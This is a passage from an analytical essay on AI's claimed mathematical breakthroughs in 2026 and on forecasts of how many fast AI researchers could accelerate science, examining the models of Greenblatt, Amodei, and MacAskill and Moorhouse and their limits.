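The most famous claim came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that every non-trivial zero of Riemann's zeta function, the function behind the oscillating terms that Ramanujan missed, has a real part of exactly 1/2. These real parts determine how far the number of primes below $x$ can be from the estimate $\operatorname{li}(x)$. If none exceeds $\beta$, the error is at most about $x^\beta$, ignoring factors that grow slowly. Before the autumn, mathematicians had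 no proof for any fixed $\beta$ below 1. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts contains a claimed proof for $\beta = 7/8$. There are about $2\times10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$, and a bound of 7/8 allows an error of about $10^{21}$ in that count, while the full hypothesis allows only about $10^{12}$.

Reports differ on how far specialists have checked Alpöge's proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* states that experts in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team has yet confirmed that the Lean file states the actual hypothesis. It also quotes the number theorist James Maynard saying he is 98 or 99% certain that the proof is correct. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite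 without any outside force. That proof depends on a numerical calculation that they had not yet released.

### Which abilities the results match

Even if many of these claims fail, machines now construct proofs at least as fast as von Neumann did, and his speed at this was what witnesses most admired in him. They also seem to exceed his range, since the October manuscripts cover algebra, geometry, number theory, logic and computer science. But a machine's time is hard to compare with his. The Navier–Stokes proof took four days because thousands of agents shared the work, so it shows the ability of a large group rather than that of a single agent.

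The agents succeeded much as von Neumann often did, by starting from an opening that other people had found, as he did with Haar's theorem and Gödel's announcement. The agents have done much less of what Gödel did, which was to look for a result that most people in the field did not expect to exist.

AI systems have also shown little of Einstein's gift for choosing a problem. People posed the 4,000 questions that OpenAI gave its model, and the Clay Institute had listed the most famous ones a quarter-century earlier. Alpöge says that he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. A human collaborator who did that would deserve much of the credit, but Alpöge's choice of approach may have made the rest possible. Nobody seems to have tested what such a model would do if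 it could pick its own questions.

It is too early to say whether any of these proofs contains a new theory of the kind Grothendieck built. Many mathematicians find them almost impossible to read. Buckmaster called the first proof Alpöge sent him, which a language model had produced, "the most horrendous I have ever read", and Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand parts of his own. Critics quoted in The Week describe OpenAI's method as brute force. This criticism is as much about style as ability, and people said similar things about Deep Blue. But a proof that nobody understands gives other mathematicians fewer ideas to build on. Hardy and others spent decades supplying the proofs Ramanujan had left out and learned a good deal from doing so, so the new proofs may also become more useful once people have worked through them.

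Outside mathematics there is less evidence, and it is less favourable to AI. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI agents tried to answer research questions from two unpublished papers on machine learning. The agents managed the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. No program could verify the answers. The agents had to decide what to measure and whether the findings supported their conclusions, which is closer to most scientists' daily work. Two papers are a very small sample, and more capable models have appeared since.

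## Estimates of what many fast artificial researchers could do

People who forecast how much machines could speed up research usually measure the machines against human researchers. They write that a system will do the work of a million researchers, think 50 times as fast as one, or match the tenth best person in the field. These correspond roughly to Bostrom's collective, speed and quality superintelligence. Ability is harder to extend upwards than number or speed, because once a machine is better than everybody, there is nobody left to compare it with.

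### From a million researchers to billions

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, combined all three units in a numerical model in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), a post he warned was more speculative than his usual ones. The model begins when an AI company no longer needs people for its own research, meaning that removing all but five or ten of them would slow it by less than 5%. He guesses that the company could then run 20,000 copies of its best AI model, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Each copy would be about as good as the tenth best AI researcher in the world and, after some time to adapt, about as good as the hundredth best person in similar professions. Together the copies would do the work of 20,000 × 50 = 1 million excellent researchers.

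Thinking faster contributes only a factor of 5 to Greenblatt's estimate of 50. He multiplies that 5 by 3 for working at all hours without getting tired, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the computation spent on each task or handing work to a cheaper, faster model, then rounds the product down from 60. The 5 happens to match Halmos's estimate of how much quicker von Neumann was than a trained audience.

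The copies then improve the company's software. Greenblatt measures the improvement in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method needs one chip to do what the old method did with ten, effective compute has grown tenfold. His median guess is that effective compute would grow a million-fold in the first year. He thinks this equals about five years of progress at the recent pace, which he puts at a factor of 15 a year (15^5 is about 760,000).

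He supposes that each factor of ten allows three times as many copies, makes each copy 1.25 times as fast and raises its ability by 1.2 SD. After six factors of ten, the figures are:

| | At the start | After one year | Greenblatt's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 14.6 million | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 191 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of researchers | 1 million | 2.8 billion | 4 billion |
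| Ability in AI research, compared with the best person | −0.5 SD | +6.7 SD | about +6 SD |
| Ability in other research, compared with the best person | −1 SD | +6.2 SD | about +6 SD |

The gap between 2.8 and 4 billion exists because he rounded his figures, mainly 3^6 = 729 up to 1,000. It is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

### How far above the best person

The SDs in this model measure the spread within a profession, not across the whole population. Greenblatt takes a profession of 2 million people and assumes that their ability follows a bell curve:

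| Distance above the median | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 SD | 1,000,000th |
| +1 SD | 317,000th |
| +2 SD | 45,500th |
| +3 SD | 2,700th |
| +4 SD | 63rd |
| +5 SD | Best on about 2 Earths |
| +6 SD | Best on about 500 Earths |
| +7 SD | Best on about 400,000 Earths |
| +11 SD | Best on about 3 × 10^21 Earths |

The best person in the profession is about 5 SD above the median, so a machine 6 SD better is at +11, further above the best researcher than the best researcher is above the median one. Greenblatt guesses that human variation ends at 7 to 9 SD, at least without aggressive genetic engineering, so he does not think a person could ever be at +11. He uses the bell curve only to extend the scale.

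He also gives a version that uses rank instead, in which each factor of ten in effective compute improves a machine's rank 20-fold, so that the 2,000th best would become the 100th best. Six factors of ten would improve its rank by a factor of 20^6, or 64 million. A machine that started as the hundredth best in its field would end up as good as the best person on 640,000 Earths, and one that started tenth would match the best on 6.4 million.

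On the bell curve in the table, those numbers correspond to only a little above +7 SD. The rank version therefore puts the machine a little over 2 SD above the best living person, while the SD version puts it 6 SD above, although both assume the same million-fold gain. They differ because each additional SD requires a larger improvement in rank than the last. Going from +4 to +5 SD improves a person's rank about 110-fold, while going from +10 to +11 would improve it about 40,000-fold. Each successive 20-fold improvement in rank therefore adds fewer SD than the one before.

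Greenblatt prefers the SD version for abilities beyond the human range. He believes the best Go program people could train today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, which the rank version would not predict. He may well be right about Go, but programs cannot practise research by playing against themselves, as they can practise Go. He thinks rank may work better near the top of the human range, where machines have improved more slowly than the SD version implies.

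### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt's 1.2 SD per factor of ten is a compromise between several comparisons. One compares the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams designed for people. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 on the mathematics part of a graduate school entrance exam, 1.4 on its verbal part, 1.2 on the law school entrance exam and 1.9 on a calculus exam, an average gain of 1.2 SD. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SD per factor of ten.

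Three later OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each did about one standard deviation better than the one before in programming and mathematics contests. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computing power as o1. Greenblatt assumes a similar increase from o1-preview to o1.

Two other comparisons give higher figures. In one, the program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth best Go player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. That is a gain of about 1.9 SD for 2.7 times the computation, or more than 4 SD per factor of ten. Greenblatt lowers this to between 2 and 4 SD, partly because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast.

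The highest figure comes from human brains. If brain size has an SD of about 12% and correlates with IQ at 0.3, then

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.12}\times 0.3\approx 20\times0.3=6,$$

so a tenfold larger brain would gain 6 SD of IQ. Other assumptions about how brain size corresponds to computation lower this to about 3. Like the earlier estimate for a doubled brain, this one extends a weak correlation far beyond the observed range. Greenblatt gives it little weight, but it pulls his estimate up somewhat.

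The comparisons with language models suggest about 1 SD or slightly less, and they deserve the most weight because language models most resemble the systems in the forecast. But these comparisons use exams and contests with known answers, taken mostly by students, whereas the forecast depends on the spread among professional researchers. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes the two.

This is still the best-supported input. The 20,000 copies, the factor of 50, the million-fold gain and its division among copies, speed and ability are all guesses, and he presents them as such. The final ability depends heavily on two of the inputs:

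| Growth in effective compute | 0.8 SD per factor of ten | 1.2 SD | 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand-fold | +1.4 SD | +2.6 SD | +5 SD |
| A million-fold | +3.8 SD | +6.2 SD | +11 SD |

Each entry shows how far the machine would surpass the best person at research in fields other than AI. None of these inputs is extreme, yet the results range from a machine slightly better than von Neumann to one too capable to compare with any human.

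Greenblatt's second method does not use effective compute. It supposes that AI systems took two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers, and that this gap is 3 SD. Five years of progress at the same pace would add 7.5 SD, close to the first method's 7.2 SD. The two years are assumed for the example, so the agreement is not independent support. If AI had already been speeding up its own development during that time, the same progress would have taken longer without its help. If it would have taken three years, the gain falls to 5 SD.

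A machine 6 SD above the best person might not be much more useful than one 1 SD above, since returns to ability could diminish. Greenblatt accepts this for some fields, but he sees no sign of it so far in AI research, because the best researchers at a company get far more from the same computing power than typical ones do. This evidence covers only the human range, and he concedes that returns might shrink just above that range. He gives a 50% chance that the systems at the end of his model could, within a year, transform technology as much as building things atom by atom would, though he says his view could change greatly.

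### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. He used the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" for the millions of copies a company could run, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Unlike most people who repeat the phrase, Amodei immediately listed what would limit such a country:

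- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have plenty of theories, and need a larger accelerator to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so far more intelligence would improve predictions only slightly.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and habits slow down the use of discoveries.
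- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

He therefore rejected the idea that the geniuses would transform the world in days. He guessed that in biology, his field before he worked on AI, they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things. The same small group of people often makes several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes. Amodei thinks hundreds more such discoveries remain to be made, and that most do not depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at once.

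The delay with CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks, because we now know which bacterial curiosity became important. Researchers in the 1980s would have had to pick it out from thousands of others, most of which led nowhere. Still, more and better biologists would have examined more of them.

Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Although both are at least a hundred times the normal pace, the two views are consistent, because extra minds can greatly increase how much research gets finished while doing much less to speed up the first results. If a new treatment needs four successive rounds of experiments that take a year each, none will be finished after one year, however many geniuses are at work, but thousands developed in parallel may be finished after five.

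In a forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader made the opposite objection, that the essay describes faster versions of top humans and gives no reason for AI to stop there. Amodei had already written in a footnote that he expected AI to keep improving itself, but thought this would affect other sciences less than people imagine because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". The reader asked how anyone could be confident that much smarter machines would find no way around the limits. Neither had evidence about such machines. Amodei acknowledged that intelligence could get around some limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

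Amodei's description has since become more ambitious. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagined a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who could take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. His earliest date was now about a year later than in 2024, when he had said it could come as early as 2026. Hindustan Times' *Country of geniuses in the data centre* (2026) reports that he told a summit in India that the world was "increasingly close" to it. In the interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

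Amodei sees more of this research than most people, but he also runs a company that sells AI. His figure of 50 million is an illustration rather than the result of a calculation.

### A century of progress in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse did calculate how much extra research effort it would take to speed up technology tenfold. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they start with a standard equation from growth economics:

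$$g=\alpha S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of technology, $S$ the amount of research effort, $A$ the level of technology, and $\alpha$ a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$, which they set at 2.4, allows for discoveries becoming harder as technology advances. It reflects the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

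If research effort grows by 4% a year, as it roughly has, technology in this equation grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate. To reach it at once, research effort must first jump by a factor of

$$10^{1/0.75}\approx 21.5.$$

Effort must then grow by 40% a year because discoveries get harder. Over the decade, this multiplies effort by 1.4^10, or about 29. The combined increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620 times. In the text, MacAskill and Moorhouse loosely describe this as a thousandfold increase.

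They think AI could supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year for ten years after it matches human research effort, or about ten million-fold in total. (Their text gives this figure as ten billion in one place, but the table and the calculation use ten million.) By their equation, this would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade. In their aggressive scenario, research effort grows a hundred trillion-fold.

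The aggressive scenario depends on AI improving its own software in a self-sustaining loop, which requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at about even. A human brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10^24 operations while growing up, and they imagine a future AI that needs 10^29 to reach the same ability. Its software could then become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. On those figures, Greenblatt's million-fold gain would make it ten times as efficient as the brain. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the limit to be further away than that, partly because evolution could not use every method of learning that engineers can.

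Duplicated work is a serious problem for copies of a single mind. If 1,000 researchers each chose at random from 1,000 promising ideas, they would try about 632 different ideas, and the other 368 researchers would duplicate someone else's work. If 1,000 identical copies ranked the ideas the same way, they would all try the same one. A manager could fix this by assigning each copy a different idea, but the group would still miss any idea that none of the copies is inclined to have.

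However, the conclusion holds even with much more duplication. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 instead of 0.75, and $\beta$ adjusted to fit the same history, the necessary increase rises from 620-fold to about 2,900-fold. At 0.25 it rises to about 290,000-fold, still well below 10 million. A $\lambda$ of 0.75 may also be too low for machines. Economists may mistake the effect of recruiting less able people as a profession grows for duplication, but the thousandth copy of an AI would be as able as the first.

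In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a more serious objection, which they credit to Phil Trammell. Suppose the rate of progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, because researchers do the most easily divided work first and additional researchers soon have little left to do. If adding one researcher today has the same effect as in the earlier calculation, 10 million times the effort would raise the rate of progress only 13-fold, and the hundred trillion-fold increase would raise it only about 25-fold, even before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case would then no longer be clear.

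Economists have estimated these equations from periods in which research effort grew about twentyfold. The two versions give similar results over that range but differ by a factor of thousands when extended to 10 million. The choice between them matters far more than the exact values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

### Waiting for experiments

Researchers also do things other than think. Suppose they spend half their time waiting for experiments, and a machine does all the rest 50 times as fast. The pace of the work becomes

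$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/50}\approx 1.96$$

times what it was. Infinitely fast thinking would only make it 2. The result depends mostly on how much of the time goes on waiting:

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 50 times as fast | Thinking 200 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1% | 34 | 67 | 100 |

A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast could finish a century's work in a decade through speed alone only if waiting took up no more than about 8% of the original time. Some mathematicians and theorists meet that condition, but most biologists do not.

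MacAskill and Moorhouse assume looser physical constraints than the table does. In one version of their equation, thinking counts for 70% of research, and laboratories, equipment and manual work count for 30%. If the physical part did not grow at all, thinking would have to increase about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold, which is still below their round figure of 10,000. But that version assumes that enough thought can always make up for a shortage of experiments, while the table assumes that no amount can.

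They have three replies, which are easier to judge with an example. Suppose a project needs ten one-month experiments, run one after another, and ten months of thinking, for a total of 20 months. Thinking 50 times as fast cuts the total to 10.2 months.

The first reply is that faster researchers would choose better experiments, because at 50 times human speed a one-month wait would give them the equivalent of four years to plan the next step. If they then needed only four experiments, the project would take 4.2 months, nearly five times faster than at the start. The second reply is that simulation could replace some of the remaining experiments. If only two were left, the project would take 2.2 months, nine times faster than at the start. Simulation works well where scientists already know the underlying laws and have enough computing power, but simulating a cell cannot reveal a mechanism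 that nobody included in the model.

Third, people could build more laboratories. Ten times as many laboratories could finish ten times as many projects a year, though each project would take just as long. Building them would take money, construction workers and technicians. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move into laboratory work at first, directed by AI scientists, and robots to take over later. That seems plausible over a decade, but not within the single year of Greenblatt's model. This problem affects his model less because it concerns AI research, where the experiments run on computers. But those experiments need the same chips as the copies do, so a company that ran more copies would have less computing power left to test their ideas.

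MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the slowest fields need not hold back the average. If half of all fields advanced 20 times as fast and the other half stopped, fields would still advance ten times as fast on average. This is true, but it makes "a century of progress" a less impressive prediction, because it might mean several centuries' worth of progress in mathematics and much less than a century's worth in medicine.

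### More minds or better ones

The century-in-a-decade estimate does not require any machine to be smarter than a human researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of people who would contribute as much, and they treat every improvement in AI as an increase in that number. They leave out abilities beyond the human level, which they say could make the growth much faster. Amodei's geniuses are somewhat better than the best people, but his argument about biology relies mainly on having many talented researchers.

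Even without the 7.2 SD of added ability, Greenblatt's model ends with the equivalent of 2.8 billion researchers, all close to the best in the world. That is about 280 times the roughly ten million people who now work in research. With $\lambda$ at 0.75 and no shortage of experiments, they would multiply the pace of progress by about 70 at first. So copying and speeding up minds of about von Neumann's level accounts for most of what makes the forecast dramatic.

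Better minds matter more if experiments are the main constraint on research. Extra copies of a researcher then spend most of their time waiting for results, and the gains have to come from choosing better experiments. Speed can partly substitute for this judgment, since a faster researcher can consider more possibilities before each experiment, but it may not help a researcher who misunderstands the problem.

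In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after four world-class players had made suggestions. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that a gain in ability can be equivalent to an enormous number of extra people. But voting is a poor way to combine people's ideas, in research as well as in chess, and scientists can divide a subject among themselves, which chess players sharing one board cannot do.

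The difference between Greenblatt's two versions, 2 SD and 6 SD of extra ability, would hardly matter if both led to the same experiments. But if the extra 4 SD meant finding the right theory after one experiment instead of ten, it could matter more than another billion copies. In Shockley's model of research output, even modest gains in ability have large effects if they apply to every step of the work.

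### Code and research in 2026

By 2026 AI had taken over a large part of one research task, programming. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company produces, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as it did in 2021–2025. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress.

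Those two findings are consistent with the calculation used for the waiting times. If programming had taken up less than 57% of the work, making it eight times as fast and changing nothing else would less than double the overall pace. The rest of the work includes choosing what to try, waiting for training runs and deciding what the results mean. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, because programmers who can produce code with little effort will write more that they don't need.

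Anthropic's figures are evidence against treating eight times as much code as eight times as much research. They are weaker evidence against Greenblatt's model, which starts from the point when machines can do all of the work. Suppose AI does some share of a project 50 times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed. When AI does half the work, the pace about doubles. At 90% it is 8.5 times as fast, and at 99% it is 34 times as fast. Most of the gain comes as the last of the work is automated, so Greenblatt should also expect slow progress during partial automation.

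Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already helping to build better AI, and that this feedback loop might be one or two years from running without people. Whether the pace then jumps depends on how much of the remaining work is human review and decisions, which more capable machines could take over, and how much is training runs that last for weeks, which the machines would still have to wait for.
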